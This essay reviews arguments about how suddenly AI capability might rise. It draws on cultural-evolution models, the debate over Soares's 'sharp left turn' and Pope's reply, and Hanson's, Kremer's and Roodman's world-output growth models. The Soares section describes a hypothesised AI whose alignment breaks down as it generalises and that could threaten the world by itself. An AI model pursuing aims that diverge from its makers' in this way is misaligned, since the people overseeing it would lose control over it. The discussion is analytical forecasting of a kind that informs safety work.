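Apes learn from one another, but their culture does not build up as human culture does. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) explores why, using a simulation in which a population invents, modifies, combines and sometimes loses skills. Small improvements in how accurately individuals copied each other were enough to make culture accumulate. The rate at which they invented entirely new skills made little difference.

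A single chain of learners, each of whom copies correctly with probability $q$, shows why accuracy matters so much. Its average length is the sum of each learner's chance of seeing the skill done properly:

$$1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

Raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, which doubles the chain from 10 learners to 20. The same five-point gain makes little difference to a poor copier. Going from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 learners to about 2.2. Longer chains leave more time for improvements. If one learner in fifteen finds a way to improve the skill, lengthening the chain from 10 learners to 20 raises the average number of improvements per chain from below one to above one.

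Real skills spread through groups, so one person's mistake rarely ends them. If each person who has a skill shows it to two others, and each learner copies it correctly with probability $q$, the skill spreads when $2q$ is greater than one. It dies out at 45% accuracy and spreads at 55%. Teaching more people can therefore make up for poor copying, but a small improvement in accuracy still has a very large effect near the threshold.

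More detailed models also contain a threshold. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), populations that already relied on social learning developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once the accuracy of that learning passed 85%. Populations that began by learning mostly alone needed nearly 100%, though the model's assumptions disfavour social learning and may exaggerate this. Accuracy also mattered in the experiments reviewed in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), where chains of volunteers passed on and improved paper aeroplanes, baskets and stone tools. Their products were more likely to improve when they could use accurate methods such as teaching or language, even if nobody understood why an improvement worked.

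So a gradual change in brains could have set off a rapid change in what humans could do. But developers have always been able to copy a trained model exactly. If inaccurate copying held other apes back, there is no such barrier to copying skills from one machine to another.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses the human case to argue that AI will advance suddenly. He expects that some team will eventually train an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so threatens the whole world more or less by itself. He calls this the sharp left turn. He thinks the AI would probably not need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

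Soares expects the AI's alignment (how well its aims match what its makers wanted) to break down at the same time. Natural selection favoured apes that had many offspring, but their human descendants invented contraception once they learned to reason about their own lives. Soares adds that a sharp left turn need not involve AI redesigning itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without redesigning their own brains.

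His evidence for suddenness is that humans put a sharp bend in the curves for what animals can do. With machines, humans far exceed other species in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. These are odd measures of suddenness, because no human flew until the balloon flights of 1783, about 300,000 years after our species appeared. Flight may have required human brains, but the timing of the bend depended on how long people took to accumulate the knowledge.

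Soares acknowledges that some people credit the human advance to the invention of culture and think nothing already inside our culture could repeat it. He declines to argue the point there, but says his view might change if AI passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, makes the argument from culture in detail:

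1. Animals learn much faster than species evolve. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a single generation.
2. In other species, this learning disappears when the animal dies, and only its genes carry over.
3. Human culture preserves some of it. If just one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.
4. The human advance therefore came from getting round a bottleneck. Brains had been improving smoothly, and they did not suddenly become much more general.
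5. AI training has no equivalent bottleneck. Developers don't run a learner for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again.
6. So the human advance is no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI.

The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. It rests on the assumption that one adjustment in a brain is worth about as much as one step of evolution, and the one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. Pope thinks both assumptions are conservative.

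Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste he attributes to evolution. He answers that each leading model uses many times more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier work would save little. For example, if each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only 11% as much as the newest. Even if each uses only three times as much, the earlier ones add up to half as much as the newest, which is far short of a hidden reserve of 100,000 times.

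Pope also looks at AI methods that resemble evolution, in which an outer process adjusts an inner learner. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learner as on the outer process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation. He concludes that no sensible developer would give the inner learner a billion times more, as evolution did.

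He still thinks fast takeoff is possible by two routes. AI could speed up AI research, or it could seek out new training data much faster than human scientists can. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human advance and easier to study beforehand. He also expects AI to become general less suddenly, because he thinks humans became so versatile by building up knowledge about more and more subjects.

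Pope's figures bear on Christiano's claim that culture overtook genetic evolution when the two had about the same speed. With 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, culture matches genetic evolution if about one in a billion survives. The surviving share must then grow more than 100,000-fold to reach Pope's one in 10,000. If it grew slowly, culture would first have been negligible, then as important as genes, and only much later dominant. Culture's enormous speed today is therefore compatible with a smooth crossover. But the calculation doesn't show how quickly the share grew after the crossover.

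### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) objects that if humans had improved steadily over millions of years and had consciously tried to maximise their number of descendants, everyone would have taken that as a reason to worry less about AI. It concludes that the actual history must therefore be some reason to worry more.

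In a reply beneath the post, Pope says the human advance was almost certain whether or not there are general causes that make intelligence jump, so observing it is no evidence about them. This is Christiano's bound with $p$ close to one.

They can both be mostly right. Suppose the human advance was certain if such general causes exist and 90% likely if they don't. If the advance had not happened, we could then rule those causes out, but the fact that it did happen multiplies their odds by only about 1.1. The record is therefore evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but it is very weak.

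That depends on Pope's explanation being right. Suppose it has an even chance of being right, and that the advance was 10% likely if his explanation is wrong and there are no general causes. The advance is then 50% likely if there are no general causes, and observing it doubles the odds that general causes exist.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to fast takeoff closely resemble culture, since people work out better ways to train other people and create better material for their children to learn from. An AI that could do research as well as a person, but much faster and in many copies, might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He imagines takeoff lasting a few years at most, after an industrial age of centuries and an information age of decades, and considers that sharp enough. This may be correct, but it depends on how much AI can speed up AI research. Pope already allows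 for such a speedup, and evidence about hominids is of little help in estimating its size.

### Culture in other animals

Jan Kulveit doubts that culture explains the human advance. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he points out that animals have many ways to pass on information without genes. They imitate, teach, transfer useful microbes and chemical signals, and leave behind changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes these "mirror neurons" as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for copying. That is debatable, since monkeys rarely imitate closely. But if evolution had repeatedly found ways to pass on information without genes, it is surprising that humans still had so much to gain from culture.

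Some animals may even accumulate improvements. Pigeons' homing routes get better over several generations when experienced birds fly with inexperienced ones, and some researchers count this as a simple kind of cumulative culture. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators even in the absence of sophisticated communication or thought* (2024) reproduces the effect with very simple simulated navigators.

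Kulveit suggests that early humans already passed on as much as was worth passing on, until something made it worth passing on more. One candidate is cultural evolution. Once each idea produced more than one copy on average, ideas could spread, compete and improve across many brains. This was a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one, and it produced discoveries such as fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits lets an animal cast a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. Animals there could have been well able to pass on the string for millions of years, and change would still be abrupt when one of them stumbled on it.

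Pope has a reasonable defence. Passing on a fixed amount of knowledge, however large, gives each generation the same head start, so progress accelerates only if the amount keeps growing. Over a million years of handaxes, each generation seems to have learned what its parents knew and added almost nothing. But this defence implies that knowledge had survived death for a very long time before the human advance, and it leaves open why the amount began to grow. Better copying, language and larger groups are all possible causes. Some would have built up gradually, and others could have been sudden.

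Kulveit argues that Pope can dismiss the human case only if he knows what caused the human advance, and that nobody knows this well enough. Kulveit doesn't claim to know that there was a discontinuity, and he is sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions about AI from human evolution.

### Learning without new data

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks he leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes divides cultural progress into three parts: generating ideas and passing them on, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on those. Pope's argument is about passing on ideas, which language models already do very well. Byrnes thinks the big change will come when AI can do all three.

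His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. This is possible because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, improved without human games because the rules determine who has won. Software that checks proofs can play the same role in formal mathematics. No such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business, where people have to rely on judgement.

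In early 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. A person who discovers a mistake can drop the false belief for good, whereas a model can notice a mistake within a conversation but its permanent knowledge stays the same until developers train it again. In a similar example from Kulveit, someone explains something new to GPT-4, opens a new chat and finds that the model has learned nothing.

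This undermines the fifth step of Pope's argument. Training may waste little, but when a conversation ends, the model loses most of what it worked out, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Developers can recover some of this by saving conversations and training later models on them. If they found a way to keep nearly all of it, AI might still gain something comparable to what humans gained from culture. The size of the gain would depend on how much of the lost learning was new and correct, and human prehistory can't be used to estimate that.

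Byrnes leaves open how sharp the change would be. He expects it to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. It would be more gradual if AI first learned to judge its own ideas in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, and only later elsewhere. It would also be more gradual if the early methods needed far more computing power than learning from human text, because developers would then have little reason to switch. A method that needed little computing power and worked in every field at once would lead to something closer to Soares's picture.

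### The second acceleration

Pope attributes the human advance to culture removing a single bottleneck, once. A commenter on his essay objects that humans have had at least two sharp left turns. The first made them far more capable than other hominids. In the second, some groups took up farming and formed complex societies that became far more capable than other human groups. Those groups already had modern brains and culture, so it is not obvious why there was a second jump.

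One commenter on Kulveit's post thinks farming is the better candidate for the sharp left turn. The commenter argues that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately ahead of other hominids, and that its technology and population grew slowly for most of its history. The commenter also stresses that farming began independently in six places, among people who had lived far apart for tens of thousands of years, which makes a single new mutation an unlikely cause. A change in climate or a similar level of accumulated knowledge would explain the timing better.

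The second acceleration is compatible with the claim that culture caused the human advance, because farming is part of culture. But it shows that progress could accelerate again after one bottleneck had been removed. Farming fed more people, and more people could discover and remember more. AI could enter a similar loop if better systems earned money that paid for chips to run more of them. Byrnes likewise thinks that humans are still in a loop of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, and that the next 100,000 years would bring even greater surprises than the last 100,000. An advance from such a loop could be rapid without resembling the one-off change that Pope describes.

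### Single minds and societies

Magnus Vinding's *Two contrasting models of "intelligence" and future growth* (2022) compares two views of capability. In the first, capability is mainly a property of single minds, so cleverer individuals drive progress. In the second, it is mainly a property of whole societies, and individual cleverness is one factor alongside tools, institutions, specialised workers and accumulated knowledge.

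If capability belongs to single minds, the natural comparison is between one chimpanzee and one human. On this view, a brain about three times as large, with some changes in design, explains why humans build Moon rockets while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. An AI that surpassed humans by a similar margin might gain similarly vast powers over us. The team that built it first could gain a large lead over everyone else, even if the rest of the world had excellent tools and weaker AIs.

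If capability belongs to societies, that comparison credits the single human with the work of billions. An AI cleverer than any scientist would still need laboratories, power stations and chip factories. If half of research time goes into thinking and half into experiments and building, an AI that made the thinking a thousand times faster would only about double the speed of research. Someone who favours the single-mind view would answer that a clever enough scientist needs far fewer experiments. Byrnes similarly says that some researchers have made much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

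The toddler experiment gives some support to the society view, because it suggests that children start with an unusual ability to learn from others and get many of their later skills that way. But the single-mind view depends on how much better an adult human brain is than a chimpanzee's at working things out alone, which the experiment doesn't show.

The society view doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff either. A company can run many copies of one AI and, with suitable training, pass what any copy learns to all the others. The copies could form their own society, with a population that doubles in months if there are enough chips. On this view, takeoff speed depends on how quickly AIs become numerous, how well they share what they learn, and how much of the physical economy they can run. As long as people still do most of the mining, building and chipmaking, a society of AIs remains part of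 human society and is limited by how fast people do that work.

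## World output read as a few changes of growth rate

Hanson counts only two changes in the world economy's growth rate, which came with farming and industry. Otherwise, on his account, output doubled at regular intervals, whatever else people invented. He modeled this pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000). He calculated that if a third change resembles the first two, world output could start doubling every couple of weeks.

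### The two-million-year series

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Hanson relied mainly on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had output statistics for the last century or two. For earlier dates he had only population estimates, which he multiplied by an estimated income per person. He assumed that income per person in poor societies rises linearly with the rate of population growth. Population grew very slowly for most of history, so his early output figures, like Roodman's, mostly follow population.

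De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC came from forty-year-old speculation, and Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates. One, based on genetic evidence, put the population two million years ago at about ten thousand. The other put it at about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson dated it to 750,000 BC. His series has 54 data points, each giving the number of people the world's output could have supported at subsistence level. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

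Only two of the 54 points cover the 1.99 million years before 10,000 BC. They fit steady growth well, with a doubling about every 220,000 years up to the second point and every 250,000 years from there to the four million people of 10,000 BC, but so few points would fit many other curves too. The geneticists had said only that their evidence could not rule out exponential growth. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, wondered whether the output estimates were independent of the exponential form that his model assumes, which is a fair worry for the hunting era.

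### Fitting the growth modes

Hanson first tried to fit world output with a sum of exponential curves, each growing at its own fixed rate. A faster curve starts so small that it makes no visible difference until it catches up with the rest. Four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, while three fitted visibly worse. A single accelerating curve, which has fewer parameters to adjust, had an average error of 10%.

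One of the four curves was awkward. It doubled every 58 years and was the largest only from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson found it hard to match to any stage of history. It seemed to be there just because plain addition makes the change from farming to industry too sharp. He therefore tried a formula that economists use for combining things that can partly replace each other, known as constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

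$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the old economy and $y$ the new one. When the power $a$ is one, the formula simply adds them. A higher power means the new economy replaces the old one, which makes the change sharper. A power between zero and one means each economy makes the other more productive, which makes the change more gradual. Three curves were enough with this formula.

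| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Total growth, sum | Doubling time, CES | Total growth, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 8.7 doublings | 224,000 years | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 doublings | 909 years | 7.6 doublings |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.2 doublings | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | over 6.3 doublings | 6.3 years | over 9.2 doublings |

In the CES fit, output grew nearly 500-fold under hunting and nearly 200-fold under farming. Hanson prefers this fit, though it is only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7% and the same number of parameters. It gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, much shorter than the 15 years he saw in recent data. The difference arises because the industrial revolution is unfinished in this fit, and the industrial mode would not become larger than the farming mode until 2020.

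The power $a$ is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better technology. The powers can be turned into years. The growth rate of the combined economy is an average of the old rate $g_1$ and the new rate $g_2$, weighted by $x^a$ and $y^a$. The time in which the weight on the new rate rises from 10% to 90% is

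$$T \approx \frac{4.4}{a\,(g_2 - g_1)}$$

The transition comes to about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry. The farming transition took longer, but it was much more abrupt relative to how slowly output grew then.

### From past speed-ups to the next one

The extrapolation is simple. It assumes that a faster mode will come and that it will speed up growth about as much as an earlier one did. With rounded doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, it goes as follows:

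1. Farming grew about 280 times as fast as hunting (250,000 / 900).
2. Industry grew 60 times as fast as farming (900 / 15).
3. If the next mode repeats farming's speed-up, output will double every 20 days or so (15 years / 280).
4. If it repeats industry's, output will double about every 90 days (15 years / 60).

Hanson's own CES figures give shorter doubling times. He divides 6.3 years, rather than 15, by speed-ups of about 240-fold and 150-fold, which gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He adds a third comparison, from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million, and human hunters multiplied about 150 times as fast. Another speed-up of that size would make the next doubling time 2.1 weeks. He calls the agreement between the three remarkably precise. But brain size is not output, as he acknowledges, so only two of the comparisons are between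 economies.

The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time of industry because it enters the calculation twice, once as the starting point and once in the size of the last speed-up. If industry doubles output every $D$ years and farming did so every 900, repeating industry's speed-up gives a next doubling time of $D^2/900$ years. The 24 years in the table below is the average since 1980 that Hanson himself gives in a later blog post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*

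| Industry's doubling time | Next doubling time, repeating farming's speed-up | Next doubling time, repeating industry's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 8 days | 16 days |
| 15 years | 20 days | 91 days |
| 24 years | 32 days | 234 days |

The choice of modes matters even more. In the fit that adds four curves, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller changes, a 15-fold speed-up followed by a 4-fold one. If the next change resembled the first of these, output would double every year; if it resembled the second, every four years. Hanson's first public announcement of the idea, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), therefore gave a range of doubling times from one month to four years. He moved to about two weeks after adopting a formula that counts the industrial revolution as a single slow change. The 58-year curve may well be an artefact, but he decided this after seeing the data,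 and it removed his slowest estimates.

The estimates in his popular articles vary as well. An essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list gives a next doubling time of 7 to 16 days. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he starts from a doubling time of 15 years, expects a 60- to 250-fold speed-up, and arrives at a week to a month, but those inputs give about three weeks to three months. The six-year doubling time in his CES fit would give roughly a week to a month.

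Even if the doubling times are agreed, two transitions are weak evidence about a third. Suppose that speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the only evidence about its centre and width is the rounded figures of 280 and 60. The standard formula then gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time falls between 11 days and about five months, and an 80% chance that it falls between 17 hours and seven years. Both ranges also assume that there will be another speed-up.

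The hunting figure is doubtful. If the population was still only ten thousand when *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, it then doubled about every 34,000 years. The farming economy would have grown only 37 times as fast as the hunting one, and another speed-up of that size would make the next doubling time about five months rather than 20 days.

### How abrupt the change would be

The model also gives the speed of the transition, which matters more for takeoff than the final growth rate. By the formula for $T$, a change to a 2.3-week doubling time would be mostly complete within three years if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, and would take about six weeks if it were as abrupt as the change to farming.

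Hanson's 2004 essay works through the gradual case year by year. He supposes that output grows by 6% in both 2039 and 2040, and that yearly growth normally fluctuates by half a percentage point. Growth rises in 2041 by no more than a normal fluctuation, then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People would have about three years between the first clear sign and the first year in which output doubles.

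This path is barely a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If growth in 2041 is 6.5%, output rises by about 97% over the four years to the end of 2044, just short of a doubling, and then more than doubles in 2045. Starting from today's 3% growth instead of 6% would make the four-year total smaller and the takeoff more clearly fast. A change as abrupt as the one to farming would be a fast takeoff by a wide margin. So someone who accepts the growth-mode model and expects another mode has some reason to expect fast takeoff, even if the next change is as gradual as the industrial revolution.

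After the transition, output would keep doubling at the new interval. If a growth mode with a two-week doubling time lasted for nine doublings, as hunting did, it would end after 18 weeks. Hanson suspects that growth this fast would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. The model cannot be used to predict what would happen then, because the past data include no case of growth reaching such a limit.

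### Where AI comes in

The model's only inputs are dates and estimates of output, so it would give the same forecast whether the next mode came from AI or some other technology. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum argues for AI separately, by elimination. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would barely change total growth. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing capital, which he put at under 10% of US output. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most human work would affect nearly everything, and factories could produce them much faster than parents can raise and educate new workers.

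He adds that this kind of growth needs only machines that do most mental tasks about as well as people, and that they would not have to become steadily more intelligent or generalise in some new way. In 2008 he thought the most likely route was to scan human brains and simulate them on computers. The forecast is therefore about how fast an economy of artificial workers could grow, and someone could accept it without believing that a single AI will suddenly leap ahead of the others.

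The argument about labour is more convincing than the extrapolation because it includes a mechanism. It also gives less extreme numbers. In Hanson's formal model, machine intelligence cuts the doubling time of the economy to "a year or so, or even much less". A year is about 25 times as long as two weeks, so the economic theory supports very fast growth but not the specific two-week doubling time extrapolated from past growth modes.

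Hanson's earlier paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998) gave reasons to doubt a sudden jump in growth. In it he explained fast growth through the supply of and demand for investment, and trends suggested that the economy might enter a fast mode in about a century and a half. He also thought a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy into very high growth quickly, because the world takes so long to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. Finney quoted this passage when he reposted the 2004 essay, and asked how Hanson would reconcile the two. One possible answer is that computers had mostly helped workers, whereas human-level machines would replace them. But companies would still need time to adopt the machines and reorganise around them, and the growth-mode model leaves out any such delay.

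### What would make the pattern repeat

Hanson's rough explanation for when modes begin is that each becomes possible only once the previous one reaches a certain scale. Farming may need hunters to live densely enough, and industry may need enough farmers. This could explain why earlier modes lasted for similar numbers of doublings. It doesn't explain why each new mode should be one or two hundred times faster than the last, and the forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on that ratio.

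Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but still regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess about what would happen if they did. That seems right about the direction, since both known changes of mode were large accelerations, but it gives far too much credence to an estimate in weeks.

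### Predictions that can be checked

Hanson tested his fits by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. The sum of four curves predicted a 35-fold increase in output, very close to the actual 37-fold increase. The CES formula predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the transition in about 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed. He concludes that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

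This is a respectable result, but the industrial mode was already well under way by 1900. A test that began before the industrial revolution would be closer to the forecast about AI. Someone in 1700 who knew only that farming had grown 280 times as fast as hunting would have predicted that output in the next mode would double about every three years. It has actually doubled every 15 to 24 years, so the prediction would have been five to eight times too fast, though still much closer than assuming that output would keep doubling every 900 years.

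The record since 2000 is worse for the version Hanson prefers. If the two modes were equal in 2020, the growth rate that year should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5%, and it should have been rising for decades. Hanson's later figures instead show growth slowing, with output doubling every 20 years on average since 1961 but only every 24 years since 1980, or about 3% a year. Part of the gap between 5.5% and 3% exists because De Long's series includes a generous allowance for new kinds of goods, but that allowance adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. The slowdown is strong evidence against the 6.3-year industrial mode, and the estimates of one to two weeks all start from that figure.

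In another post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson defended the model with archaeological evidence. If hunting was a single growth mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. He pointed to findings that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had believed, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many objects typical of later villages. These findings fit his account, but they would fit a single accelerating curve just as well, because they date certain practices and don't measure how fast population or output grew. One reader asked him to announce future tests before seeing the data. Hanson described the data on animals, foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor".

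The same post also changes the model without saying so. In the paper, the change to farming was far sharper than the change to industry. In the post, he held that the two were about equally smooth, and that growth accelerated towards the farming rate from around 100,000 until about 5,000 years ago. Putting the industrial revolution's power of 0.094 into the formula for farming stretches that transition from 2,400 years to about 60,000, which roughly agrees with his new dates. This change removes the forecast of a six-week transition and leaves the three-year one as the main forecast. He expected the next change to take less than five years and to leave the economy doubling every month or faster.

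Hanson has usually stated the forecast cautiously. In the abstract of the paper's final version, he claims only that the data "weakly suggests" a coming mode with a doubling time of days. His IEEE Spectrum article was published with the words "I expect it to follow" a discontinuity more dramatic than farming or industry. Hanson later wrote that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had used "may".

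More recently, he has described a future in which the next mode might not arrive for centuries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, and that falling birth rates will shrink the population after a peak in perhaps 30 years. He estimates that unless cheap human-level AI comes first, the world will get less than about 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation at the current pace before innovation nearly stops. On this view, another acceleration depends on whether people build such AI in time, which the regular spacing of past modes does not guarantee.

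## World output read as one accelerating curve

Other economists see one accelerating process where Hanson sees separate growth modes. A larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas enlarge the economy. If AI could replace people in this loop, growth might accelerate again, so it matters whether the loop drove past growth.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a formal model. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. So if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. The simplest version of the model has four steps:

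1. Output depends on technology, people and land, and the amount of land is fixed.
2. Population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. If land accounts for a third of output, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.
3. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.
4. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which means that the growth exponent $B$ is one.

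Kremer also considers what happens if ideas get harder to find. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of research, his result simplifies to

$$B = 1 - f\beta$$

Here $f$ is the share of output that comes from inputs that cannot expand with the economy, such as land, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of technology divides the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve by $2^{\beta}$. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is one and $f$ is a third, $B$ is about 0.67, so growth still accelerates, because the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty of the research.

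To test the model, Kremer compiled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. The annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for every extra billion people, and a fitted straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. But most of that variation occurred in modern times. The table below averages his figures over longer periods and compares them with the fitted line.

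| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 to 7 | 0.009% | 0.003% |
| 4000–1000 BC | 7 to 50 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39% | 0.39% |
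| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 0.63% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03% | 1.16% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.90% | 2.10% |

The line fits very well from 1700 onwards and poorly before that. Population grew about 60-fold between 4000 BC and 1500, yet its growth rate was hardly higher at the end of that period than at the start. Early farming populations grew several times faster than the line implies. If population had followed the line exactly from four million in 10,000 BC, it would have taken about 48,000 years to explode, instead of 12,000.

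Kremer argues that the pattern began before the industrial revolution. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. When he gave long periods more weight, population significantly predicted growth in every sample that ended after 4000 BC. But these samples start before farming, so the arrival of farming alone could produce this result. The faster growth after AD 1 would be better evidence of a feedback loop, though it depends on the population estimate for AD 1.

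### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions and doesn't depend on growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have developed better technology and ended up more densely populated.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
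|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

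That figure treats every order as equally likely, but larger regions have other advantages, such as more species to domesticate and a lower chance that a drought will affect the whole region. The model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. To explain the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer has to assume that each extra billion people adds more than six times as much growth as in his regression on world population. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimated density. He blames this partly on poor data and partly on the model's simplicity. The comparison is still some evidence that isolation and small populations slow technology down, and the lost Tasmanian tools are hard to explain in any other way.

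### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman applied a similar model to world output and made chance part of it. He credits Kremer with bringing proper statistics to the subject but finds a flaw in the method. Kremer adds a separate random error to the growth of each period, whereas a real shock changes everything that follows it. A plague that delays an invention by a century also delays whatever people would have built on it. Roodman's equation applies shocks continuously:

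$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

The first term is growth that depends on the size of output $Y$. The second is usually negative and represents wear and forgotten knowledge. In the third, $dW$ is a random shock, and $\sigma$ sets how large the shocks are.

The same equation can therefore produce different histories. Roodman fitted it to estimates going back to one million BC and then simulated 99 histories from that starting point. Output took off in one and dwindled in the other 98. In the version he mildly prefers, which starts in 10,000 BC, eventual takeoff is almost certain, and most of the actual record lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The estimated chance that output never explodes is about one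 in $10^{69}$, but this should not be read as a real-world probability because it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct.

With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for $B$, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If output is growing at 3% a year, the next doubling takes about 19 years, and the three after it take about 13, 9 and 6. The whole infinite series of doublings takes about 61 years, so counting from 2019, output becomes infinite around 2080. With $B$ equal to one and the same starting growth rate, the next doubling takes about 17 years and the whole series about 33.

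Roodman's date is more than 30 years earlier than 2080 because his fitted curve implies much faster recent growth than actually occurred. On a smooth curve, the time left before infinity is $1/(Bg)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate. For that to equal 28 years in 2019, output would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. In one version of his abstract, Roodman acknowledges that the model has trouble with the stable growth of recent decades and suggests that a model with several interacting variables might do better.

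The fit also depends on how much recent data he includes. When he used annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, $B$ fell from 0.55 to 0.43. He attributes this to short-term ups and downs in the economy, which a model of long-run growth isn't meant to capture. But growth also hasn't accelerated since 1950, so giving those years more weight lowers the estimate.

At the industrial revolution, the model errs in the other direction and predicts too little growth. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. That isn't a severe failure for an equation with so few parameters. But if the industrial revolution was a separate event, we would expect growth to rise too quickly for a single curve and then level off, as it did.

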